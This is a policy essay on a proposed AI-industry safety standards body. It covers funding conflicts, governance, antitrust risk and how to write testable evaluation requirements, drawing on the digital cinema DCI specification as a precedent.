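Much of the criticism concerns funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the customers of credit-rating agencies. A bank selling a bond pays an agency to rate how likely the borrower is to repay. If the agency is too strict, the bank can take its next bond to another agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the public lost trust in the system.

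The comparison is closest when a developer can choose its evaluator. Suppose an AI company releases three models a year and pays a laboratory $2 million to test each one. A laboratory that fails one of them may lose $6 million in annual business, and a laboratory known for leniency may gain it. Even an honest laboratory might therefore give the developer the benefit of the doubt when results are unclear, as they often are in AI testing.

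FINRA has less of this problem even though the industry pays for it, because a broker has no other regulator to go to. Its budget of $1.3 billion is also spread across more than 3,000 members, an average of about $400,000 each, so few firms could do it much harm by leaving. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split SAFA's costs equally, each could take away a third of the budget. DCI depended just as heavily on a few members, but among the studios only Sony, through a sister company, had projectors to protect.

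A board with a majority of outsiders could help. FINRA has one, though it took a scandal to bring that about. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. But Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift," in which the public members acquire new interests over the years and the board's attention moves away from public priorities.

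They would therefore split up the work and fund each part differently. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions, such as a partnership between the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and access to their models for several years in one agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

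Hassabis would presumably reply that only industry has enough money. That is a serious objection for testing, which can use a great deal of computing and needs staff who could earn far more at an AI company. It is weaker for the specification, because a few dozen experts can draft one without a data centre, and a government or foundation could afford to pay them. The drafters would still need developers' help, since much of what they need to know about frontier models is confidential.

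Thomas is less worried. He argues that any regulator may fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and that technology companies already influence policy through lobbying the public can't see. He would prefer a formal process in which outsiders can comment and an agency can overrule the industry. Industry fees would also let the body pay market salaries. This is a good defence of the body he proposes, which Congress would create and a new federal agency would supervise. It is a much weaker defence of SAFA, because the industry would influence SAFA with no agency supervising it.

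### Outsiders and their objections

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Open-weight developers have the same complaint. The first evaluations would not cover them, but SAFA could settle the definitions and test methods before these developers had any say, and they might then have to follow those rules.

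Thomas argues that the expense of complying would not keep many competitors out, because a frontier model already requires billions of dollars in computing. That seems right for a test fee of a few million dollars. But the argument doesn't address Gomez's point about participation, or rules that some developers could follow at little cost and others could not follow at all, such as a duty to withdraw a model after release. If the board included open-source representatives, as Hassabis suggested, they could object to such a rule while it was still a draft.

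Foreign governments have a similar grievance. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They recommend giving allied governments and public-interest groups seats from the start. DCI was also an American industry group, but it could pass much of the detail to SMPTE and eventually to ISO, where other countries had a vote. When the SAFA talks began, no AI equivalent of SMPTE was already working on the same specification, or at least none that the founders have said they would rely on.

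Others object to private control altogether. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers should inform the standards but that government must have final authority to set and enforce them. It says that over the previous two years, each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws a similar lesson from finance, that a self-regulatory body can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

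Frazier worries that a private body with FINRA's powers would be too strong. If developers needed its certificate to release a model, it could decide which companies stayed in business. American courts let private bodies help regulate only when public officials keep ultimate control. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. More supervision would solve the legal problem but bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Frazier would divide the work among several specialised bodies, each under an agency that knows the field, and leave government to decide whether to block a model or punish a company.

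His concern applies to SAFA only if a law makes its approval compulsory. For now the risk is that SAFA will have too little power. But the founders would be wise to separate writing standards from deciding on individual models from the start, since splitting an established body later would be awkward.

### Choices for the founders

If the founders admit only companies that already agree with them, they can finish a specification sooner, as the studios did, but they would then have to persuade everyone else to accept it. Hassabis's threshold is probably a better basis for membership than an invitation, because a company would know in advance what would make it a member. The founders could still set the threshold just above or just below a competitor's best model. An independent panel could set it instead.

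The voting rule matters more as the body grows. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of accepting a given strict requirement, independently of the others. If adoption must be unanimous, a body of three will adopt the requirement 51% of the time and a body of six only 26%. If a majority is enough, the figure is about 90% for both, counting four votes out of six as a majority. Real members bargain with one another, so they would agree unanimously more often than this. But they would do so partly by weakening the requirement until the most reluctant member accepted it.

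A majority could also misuse its votes. Two of three developers could adopt a test that mainly delayed the third and call it a safety measure. The outvoted company might then leave, as members of any voluntary body can. FINRA can overrule a member because leaving would put the firm out of business, whereas DCI had to keep its members content. As long as SAFA is voluntary, each large developer will have something close to a veto, regardless of the voting rules in the charter.

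The founders could weaken that informal veto by giving independent directors a majority of the board and publishing every draft, along with each member's objections. A developer that resigned over a requirement would then have to do so publicly, with its reasons already known. The founders could also ask members to pay for several years in advance, so that a company that left would forfeit its money and the body would keep its budget. These measures need no new law, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up some control over a body they are paying to create.

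## Writing rules together without breaking competition law

The founders of a standards body are competitors meeting to agree on what their products must do, whatever voting rule they choose. Courts and regulators have long been suspicious of such meetings. The film studios wrote their specification together but left each studio to decide alone what to do with it. AI developers could do the same, though they would give up more than the studios did.

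### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts sort agreements into two groups. Under the "per se rule", they nearly always condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without asking why the companies made them. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", under which a judge or jury weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Felstead notes that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason.

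A common film format would probably comply with competition law. It ends competition between formats, but it lets every manufacturer compete for every cinema. If the studios had instead written the specification so that only one company's projectors could meet it, in return for a share of that company's profits, the document might have looked much the same, but it would have protected that company from its rivals.

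The Supreme Court has observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. If those products belong to a competitor, the companies that wrote the standard profit from it, and both the competitor and customers can sue. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the actual loss.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its members should not bid against one another on price, because this would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and only Congress can decide otherwise. An AI developer could therefore not defend an agreement just by showing that racing its rivals is dangerous.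 It would do better to show that the agreement improves competition, for example by giving hospitals and banks safety results they can compare.

### Protection short of an exemption

Congress has given joint work some protection. A 1984 law covered joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 added joint production, and an amendment in 2004 added organisations that develop standards. Under these laws, a court must judge an agreement by the rule of reason, though it may still find it illegal. The laws also limit damages to the actual loss if the organisers notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days.

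The 2004 amendment protects a standards organisation only if its procedures are open, balance the interests of those affected, allow appeals and aim at consensus. An organisation of only three developers would probably not qualify, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a legal reason to admit outsiders to SAFA. The amendment does not protect the companies that take part, however, so all three would still face triple damages for their own conduct within SAFA.

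Companies can also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department, which will say in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC similarly gives advisory opinions. A business review letter covers only the plan described, and it does not stop a customer or a foreign regulator from suing. A test specification would suit this procedure well, since the developers could attach the draft.

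The two agencies currently have no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained when it asked them for guidance on AI safety work. The agencies opened a joint inquiry on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, and were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the guidelines should cover. The developers therefore began planning SAFA with little official guidance on what competition law allowed.

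### A packed meeting and a letter about boilers

Two Supreme Court cases show how a respectable standards body can end up in court. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned conduit, the piping that carries electrical wires through a building. Steel conduit dominated the market, and Indian Head made a plastic version. In 1980 it asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and members were to vote on the proposal at the annual meeting.

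Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, worked with other steel companies to defeat the proposal. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Allied Tube's recruits included sales staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

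Although the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, a jury found Allied Tube liable and put Indian Head's loss at $3.8 million, which was tripled to $11.4 million. Allied Tube argued that because governments would copy the code, it had only been trying to influence legislation, as Americans have a right to do. The Supreme Court disagreed because a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature.

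In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a few people harmed a competitor without any vote. The society publishes a safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller led the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, and Hydrolevel had begun to win customers with a rival version that included a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code.

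He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such devices might be unsafe. The society sent the reply out on its own letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. The society as a whole had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the Supreme Court held it liable because the men had appeared to speak for it.

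An AI standards body would get many letters like that one. A developer might ask whether a test still counts if the model has an extra software tool, or whether it must repeat the test after a small update. The people best able to answer work for the developer's competitors. The body could sensibly bar them from drafting any answer that affects a rival's model, and it could publish every question and reply. It would also need to stop companies from packing a vote, perhaps by limiting each to one vote however many of its employees join.

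Most of the studios had little to gain by keeping a particular projector off the market. Developers writing tests for each other's models would have more to gain by keeping a rival's model off the market, which would put them closer to the position of the steel companies.

### DCI certifies nothing

DCI announced its plans for compliance testing on 12 September 2006. It had hired the Fraunhofer Institute that February to write test procedures, which it expected to have by November. DCI would give the finished procedures free to anyone who asked. For about six months after DCI approved them, Fraunhofer would train outside organisations to use them, and those organisations could then offer testing as a service.

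DCI itself would not certify any equipment. According to the announcement, printed in Widescreen Review's *Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI) Announces Compliance Testing Process* (2006), each studio would "individually and independently" decide:

- whether digital cinema systems had to comply with the specification at all, and to what extent
- how a manufacturer must demonstrate that its equipment complied
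- which testing companies or institutions it would accept.

Each studio would publish its own answers through a website or a contact listed on DCI's site. In theory, a manufacturer could have faced six different sets of requirements for one projector.

Sixteen associations of cinema owners from Europe and North America signed a joint letter calling for a single international certification programme. Giardina's *Digital cinema moves towards compliance* quotes their argument that specifications and standards alone could not guarantee a minimum level of performance. A cinema owner buying a projector would also prefer the simplicity of one certificate that every studio accepted.

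DCI gave no reason for refusing to certify, but concern about competition law is a plausible inference. If DCI had certified projectors and its members had agreed to supply films only for certified ones, a manufacturer whose projector failed certification could have accused the major studios of a joint boycott. The phrase "individually and independently" also suggests an antitrust lawyer's drafting. DCI may also have had other reasons, since a certifier can face claims when certified equipment fails, and a studio might have wanted to keep the decision about its own films.

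The claim that Tom McGrath of Paramount sought antitrust waivers so that the studios could set up DCI should not count as evidence that DCI had the government's permission. The claim is often repeated, usually without a source, and it is doubtful as worded because the Justice Department has no general power to waive the Sherman Act. McGrath might have asked for a business review letter or held informal talks with officials. But the department normally publishes its review letters, and nobody who repeats the claim cites one.

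### Two inquiries into the studios

The studios had reason to be careful in 2002. The Justice Department was already investigating Movielink, a venture of Sony, Warner Bros., MGM, Paramount and Universal that would rent films over the internet. It was also looking into Movies.com, a similar plan that Disney and Fox abandoned in the spring of 2002. Together, the two ventures included all seven of DCI's founders.

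The investigators worried mainly that Movielink's partners might use it to collude, or might become less willing to license films to competing services. The partners together took about half of American box office revenue. But under Movielink's agreements each studio set the price and release date of its own films, and the department found no evidence that the venture had raised prices or reduced output. It closed the case in June 2004. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Closes Antitrust Investigation into the Movielink Movies-on-Demand Joint Venture* (2004) warns against drawing broad conclusions from the decision, which depended on partly confidential facts.

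Even so, Movielink and DCI had the same basic design, in which the studios shared a technical system and each made its own commercial decisions. DCI wrote specifications and sold nothing, so it should have worried the department less than Movielink, which rented out its owners' films.

European officials had more objections, but their inquiry concerned the studios' contracts for financing cinema equipment, not DCI's specification. Under these contracts, a distributor paid a fee for each digital film shown, which helped repay the cost of the projector. The contracts promised each major studio the best terms any other distributor obtained, according to a summary of the case on JD Supra. The European Commission feared that this promise would make it harder for small independent distributors to get their films into the newly equipped cinemas.

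Suppose the major studios pay €600 per film and an independent distributor can afford only €400. The company that financed the projector might accept €400 from the independent, since a small fee is better than none. But under the clause it would then have to cut the studios' fee to €400 too. With twenty studio films for every independent one, it would gain €400 from the independent and lose €4,000 from the studios, so it would refuse. The studios agreed to change their contracts, and the Commission closed the inquiry on 4 March 2011 without a full formal investigation.

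AI developers could make the same mistake even if their specification contained nothing objectionable. If the three largest developers each required a testing laboratory to give them its best price, the laboratory would hesitate to offer a start-up a discount. The start-up might then be unable to afford the shared tests, even though they were open to everyone.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, writing that the US government did not need to join the developers' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Both statements appear in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*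 (2026).

Altman and Amodei may both have been right, since they were talking about somewhat different things. Altman wanted to give the public confidence in AI safety, which developers can partly do by agreeing on tests. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate how fast they advance, which is much riskier legally. If "waiver" means a promise by the Justice Department not to sue, private plaintiffs could still sue, and only Congress could stop them.

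Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no exemption had become law by the time Amodei published his essay. The administration was unsympathetic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the official reaction under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

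A waiver in the United States would not help in Europe. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody to ask. This is a slight exaggeration, because the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Under its published guidelines on standards, an agreement is normally safe if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. DCI's specification met the last condition, but its closed membership would have failed the first. The EU's competition chief seems to see less need for joint restraint, judging by the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same article reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

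In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted agency guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. Another noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption and said explicit coordination would otherwise be a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published no vote counts, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of its balance.

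Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over a waiver (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Others want Congress to go further than guidance, and an article in Lawfare suggests a legal safe harbour modelled on the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A safe harbour would be useful for incident reports, but a developer that only wants to use the same test as its rivals probably doesn't need one.

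### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they say that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop.

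The plaintiffs' evidence is public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and on 15 September the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky. If that argument succeeds, it will discourage companies from raising legal concerns openly.

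The plaintiffs object to what they call replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint" (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not say that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also trace the coordination to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But that statement asked for government support, and American law generally protects such requests even when competitors make them together.

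The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have dismissed complaints that allege only that rivals behaved alike. Four executives praised the same idea, which goes beyond behaving alike, but none of them is known to have promised a particular delay. Lehane confirmed private contact, but it concerned safety standards. The plaintiffs will also need to show a loss, which is difficult because OpenAI released a new flagship model in November.

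There were no reports of a ruling by early December 2026, but the suit may affect how companies behave in the meantime. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the filing, it said the model had failed OpenAI's own standards. By the plaintiffs' reasoning, withholding the model was lawful if OpenAI decided alone. Any developer that withholds a model while meeting its rivals every few weeks would be wise to record its reasons carefully.

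### Which agreements are safest

A joint body could ask its members to agree on very little or a great deal. The table lists four possible agreements, from least to most legally risky, using the example of an evaluation in which a model tries to break into a computer.

| Agreement | What the members promise | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | To use the same network, tools and computing budget | Rule of reason, with little risk if anyone can use the test |
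| Shared pass marks | To call a model safe on this test only if it succeeds in under 10% of runs | Rule of reason, with more risk if the mark singles out a rival |
| Joint refusal to release | To keep any model that fails off the market | Uncertain, possibly illegal per se |
| Agreed slowdown | To train no larger model for six months | Probably illegal per se |

OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards shared methods in 2025, when each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models and published the findings. Using the same test would mainly make results easier to compare. Members should still keep launch dates, prices and unreleased products out of their discussions, because regulators may treat exchanging such information as a violation in itself. They should also publish their methods. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 40 large companies early access to a powerful model so that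 they could secure their systems, and ProMarket criticises the project for leaving competitors outside the group at a disadvantage. A secret test available only to members would invite the same complaint, though some test questions have to stay secret to be useful.

A pass mark needs more care, because it divides products into good and bad. Suppose three members' models succeed in 7%, 8% and 9% of runs, and an outsider's model in 12%. If the members set the maximum at 10% after seeing these scores, the outsider would have some basis for a lawsuit. The same limit would be far easier to defend if independent experts had set it a year earlier, based on evidence about how much help an attacker needs.

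The members must also remain free to do better than the pass mark. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. An AI company that agreed not to advertise a 2% score, to avoid embarrassing partners who scored 9%, would be making a similar mistake.

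A joint refusal to release is harder to classify. Felstead considers a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which one auditor tests every developer's models. If any model fails, all the developers pause some of their work. He thinks the companies could make a respectable case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests objective. But one company's failure would reduce another company's output, which looks a lot like an illegal restriction. A narrower promise, under which each developer withholds only its own failed models, should be somewhat safer, though it would still be a promise among rivals about what to sell.

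Felstead sees considerable risk in a direct contract among developers to pause, because courts ordinarily treat agreements to restrict output as illegal under the per se rule. A court might make an exception for such an unfamiliar arrangement, but it would be unwise to start a standards body counting on that exception.

DCI's solution matches the first two rows of the table. The studios agreed on the tests and on what counted as a pass, and each then decided for itself what to do about equipment that failed. AI developers would lose more by this arrangement than the studios did. A binding promise would have solved the problem in the earlier example of two developers tempted to skip a safety test, but competition law makes such a promise risky.

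Developers could still get part of the benefit lawfully. A developer may decide by itself to keep testing as long as it sees its rivals testing, and *Twombly* confirms that parallel behaviour without an agreement does not break section 1. A joint body could help by having every result published, so each developer can see what the others did. Customers could also decide independently to buy only models that pass. To guarantee that no rival will release a failed model, developers will probably need a law that forbids it. Felstead points out that a developer that pauses because the law requires it does not violate antitrust law.

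## Writing requirements that can be tested

Rivals who can lawfully share a test still have to write it, and it is only useful if two laboratories would get the same result from it. The first objective in DCI's 2005 specification is a theatrical experience "better than what one could achieve now with a traditional 35mm Answer Print". An answer print is the carefully made copy that filmmakers approve before a laboratory makes ordinary prints for cinemas, so the studios wanted to surpass a picture that was already better than most audiences ever saw. No laboratory could check this objective, because two people can watch the same screen and disagree about whether it looks better than film.

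### From "better than film" to numbers

Digital Cinema Initiatives turned most of this aim into measurable quantities. A 4K picture had to fit a frame 4,096 pixels wide and 2,160 high, and a 2K picture had to fit one 2,048 wide and 1,080 high. A very wide film filled the width and left some rows unused. The normal speed was 24 frames per second, with 48 as an option for 2K.

Each pixel has three 12-bit colour values, each with 4,096 possible levels. With too few levels, a clear evening sky breaks up into visible bands. In a guideline on the system's colour encoding, SMPTE (2010) explains that 12 bits are enough to eliminate such flaws from the encoded colours.

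At 36 bits per pixel, an uncompressed 4K frame takes up almost 40 megabytes. DCI required JPEG 2000 compression and limited each compressed frame to 1,302,083 bytes, about a thirtieth of the original size. At 24 frames per second, that comes to 250 megabits per second, or at most 225 gigabytes of image data for a two-hour film. Manufacturers therefore knew the maximum data rate their equipment had to handle, and anyone could check a film against the limit by counting bytes. However, the limit does not guarantee that the compression is "visually lossless", as DCI wanted, because only a viewer can judge that.

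DCI set a brightness target of 48 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) at the centre of a white screen. This unit measures how much light each square metre of screen sends towards the audience. DCI allowed a deviation of 2.4 cd/m² in the review rooms where filmmakers judge colour and 10.2 cd/m² in public cinemas, so a cinema could measure anywhere from 37.8 to 58.2 cd/m². Tighter limits would have made brightness more consistent between cinemas, but they cost more to achieve and maintain because lamps fade with age and screens get dirty.

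The specification also connects the light on the screen to the numbers in the file. For a brightness of Y, the file holds the value

Y′ = 4095 × (Y / 52.37)^(1/2.6), rounded to a whole number.

If Y is 48, then 48 / 52.37 is about 0.917. Raising that to the power 1/2.6 gives 0.967, and multiplying by 4095 gives 3960. DCI's white test pattern uses this value, and every projector that receives it should produce 48 cd/m² on the screen. The exponent of 2.6 makes the steps between dark tones finer than between bright ones, because the eye notices smaller differences among dark tones.

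DCI and SMPTE left projector design to manufacturers, who could still compete on it. SMPTE describes a "Reference Projector" entirely by its performance, so any lamp, chip or lens that achieves that performance is acceptable. Manufacturers could put the decryption unit inside the projector, which DCI preferred, or in a separate box with an encrypted connection. A 4K projector had to enlarge a 2K picture to exactly twice its width and height, but DCI did not prescribe the method.

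### Measuring the brightness of one screen

A target of 48 cd/m² still leaves room for argument, because a reading depends on where the tester sits and what the projector is showing. SMPTE's *D-Cinema Quality* (2006) settles most of these questions. Together with DCI's instructions on preparing the room, it gives roughly this procedure for a cinema:

1. Turn on the projector and let it warm up for 20 to 30 minutes. Set the room lights as they would be during a film.
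2. Focus the lens, choose the picture format that covers the most screen, and show full white.
3. Place a light meter in the middle of the row nearest the centre of the seating, about 1.1 metres above the floor, where a viewer's eyes would be.
4. Point it at the centre of the screen. The meter must take in an angle of no more than 2 degrees, average out any flicker, and be accurate to within 0.5 cd/m².
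5. Check that the reading is between 37.8 and 58.2 cd/m².

The tester measures light reflected from the screen, so the result depends on the lamp, the projection window and the screen. A good projector can fail in a cinema with an old, yellowed screen, and SMPTE warns that the projector itself will probably have to meet tighter limits for the whole installation to pass.

The meter is also imprecise. If it shows 38.0, the true brightness could be anywhere from 37.5 to 38.5, so it could be below the lower limit. SMPTE's standard applies the limits to the reading, so this cinema passes. The possible error is only half a unit, which is unlikely to bother anyone much.

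Dark pictures are harder to measure. SMPTE's guideline calls for a meter accurate to 0.007 cd/m² in black scenes, but even such a meter could not distinguish a file value of 0 from one of 125. Stray light from exit signs makes measurement harder still. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, developed a glossy black tube 61 centimetres long to block it, according to Laser Focus World's *Film industry pursues real-world measurements for digital cinema*. The Inter-Society Digital Cinema Forum (ISDCF), where cinema companies discuss technical problems, helped to run a project to measure real cinemas. ISDCF's *DCPL Status* (2020) records that someone had questioned whether the project's low-light measurements were valid.

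SMPTE's engineers found that some digital projectors met the colour limits at every specified point on the screen but had objectionable patches of colour between those points. They could have added more measuring points, but they decided it was easier for someone to show a white picture and look at it.

### Where version 1.0 was vague

Some of DCI's first requirements had no measurement. The specification describes flicker and the blurring of moving highlights as hard to quantify, and sets a goal of keeping them from distracting the audience. Two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a projector had met that goal.

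In other places the document contradicted itself. The text required the edges of the screen to be at least 75% as bright as the centre, but the table a page later allowed 70% in cinemas. A screen at 72% would pass or fail depending on which page the tester read. The following year, SMPTE's standard set the figure for the sides at 75%. Under SMPTE's later guideline, prose overrides tables when the two conflict.

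One sentence in DCI's first specification required "system inoperability" between two parts of the security equipment. DCI evidently meant interoperability, the ability to work together, and probably no manufacturer took the sentence literally. But six studios had given it final approval after three years of work, so an AI body should expect some mistakes of this kind in its first version too.

Missing details in the DCI specification did more damage than small mistakes. DCI listed the facts that must accompany a picture file, such as its size and frame rate, but thought it too early to fix how the file should record them. For subtitle fonts, the specification referred to a standard that did not exist yet, under the placeholder number "ISO/IEC 00000". Manufacturers who wanted to sell equipment in 2006 had to fill in these gaps themselves, which naturally led to the conflicting interpretations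 that Russ Wintner described. The industry used an interim package format, known as Interop, until the SMPTE version was ready. Distributors then had to manage a long changeover, during which some cinemas could play only Interop.

### Standards, errata and new versions

Before DCI existed, Rast accepted in *SMPTE Technology Committee on Digital Cinema*, a report on the committee's first year, that the whole job was too big for any one organisation. The studios seem to have valued SMPTE's help. An April 2005 presentation, available from ISDCF (2005), lists "We need a standard… who better than SMPTE!!" among the lessons of the early trials.

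SMPTE adopted some of DCI's requirements unchanged and adjusted others. SMPTE's image standard (2006) has the same three combinations of picture size and frame rate as DCI's specification. For brightness in review rooms, however, SMPTE widened the tolerance from ±2.4 to ±3.5 cd/m², so a room measuring 51 cd/m² would have failed DCI's original test but passed SMPTE's. ISO then published the brightness standard internationally as *D-Cinema Quality* (2008), which reproduces SMPTE's pages, including the original page numbers.

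This process also made the format available to people who had not helped write it. The Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists the unencrypted digital cinema package among the library's preferred formats for films.

Both organisations tried to protect equipment that cinemas had already bought. DCI promised that nobody would have to upgrade an installed decoder, the part that decompresses the film, and ruled out future changes that would stop one from working. Schnuelle, who worked on image technology at Dolby, described a similar policy at SMPTE, under which a revision could add features but must "not make thousands of units in the field obsolete". By 2019, for example, SMPTE had extended its image standard to cover films at 25 and 30 frames per second (SMPTE, 2019).

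DCI corrected its document through lists of errata. Anyone could suggest a correction by email, but the members had to agree before it took effect (DCI, 2013). Some errata made larger changes, such as one in August 2013 that replaced the whole section on labelling sound channels.

Digital Cinema Report has a persuasive explanation for the modest name. The contracts that financed cinema equipment required it to comply with DCI's specification, so a substantial change could have upset multi-year agreements. DCI still approved version 1.1 in April 2007. A text of version 1.2 that included the accumulated errata followed in October 2012, and DCI approved version 1.3 on 27 June 2018.

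On the same day, DCI's members approved a memorandum on LED screens, which produce their own light and need no projector. DCI (2018) acknowledged that the specification and test plan had been "crafted with projection systems in mind" and that the new screens needed their own specifications. Although the studios had been careful not to favour any kind of projector, they had still assumed that cinemas would use projectors.

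By May 2026 both documents had reached version 1.5.0, according to meeting notes from ISDCF (2026). DCI had deleted several requirements, including one for cinemas' control systems to collect playback records within 24 hours. Someone at the meeting asked whether DCI had considered the tests that depend on collecting those records. The test plan had also changed how laboratories measure one kind of contrast, so projectors' results under the old and new plans may not be comparable. An AI body would run into both problems much sooner, because it would have to revise its tests more often.

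### What AI developers could agree on first

DCI and SMPTE wrote four kinds of requirement, and an AI specification would need the same four. The table illustrates them with the earlier example of a model trying to break into a computer.

| Kind of requirement | In digital cinema | For an AI break-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Measure brightness from the middle of the seating | Use the same network, tools and computing budget |
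| Report format | Give colour as standard x and y coordinates | Publish the number of tasks, attempts and successes |
| Pass mark | Between 37.8 and 58.2 cd/m² | Solves under 20% of tasks |
| Required safeguard | Encrypt any connection that carries the film to the projector | Monitor accounts for attempted break-ins |

A report format is probably the easiest requirement for rivals to accept. It would not require any developer to change its model or delay a release, and each could keep using its own tests. Readers would at least learn when two scores came from different tests. The main objection is likely to be secrecy, since a developer may not want competitors to know how much computing power it used, but it could report a range instead of an exact figure.

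Methods should come next. A method sets no pass mark for a company to fail, but agreeing on one takes more negotiation, because each company has built tools that suit its own models and will want the common setup to resemble its own.

Pass marks are harder to agree on because each developer already knows roughly how its own model would score. A company whose model solves 25% of the tasks has a reason to argue for a limit of 30%. Safeguards are harder still, since they cost money for as long as a model is on sale and may drive away customers.

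Developers could therefore publish the first two kinds of requirement while they argue about the other two. A year of comparable results would also inform that argument by showing everyone what a limit of 20% would mean in practice.

### A draft clause

Suppose the developers have got as far as a pass mark. "The model must solve under 20% of break-in tasks" sounds precise, but a developer could meet it in a dozen ways without making the model any less able. A testable version might read:

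1. *Model.* The developer shall test the version it intends to release, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, and shall repeat the test after any further training.
2. *Test setup.* The tester shall use release 1.0 of the shared network, instructions and tools.
3. *Attempts.* The model shall make one attempt at each of 400 different tasks.
4. *Computing budget.* Each attempt shall end after eight hours or ten million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
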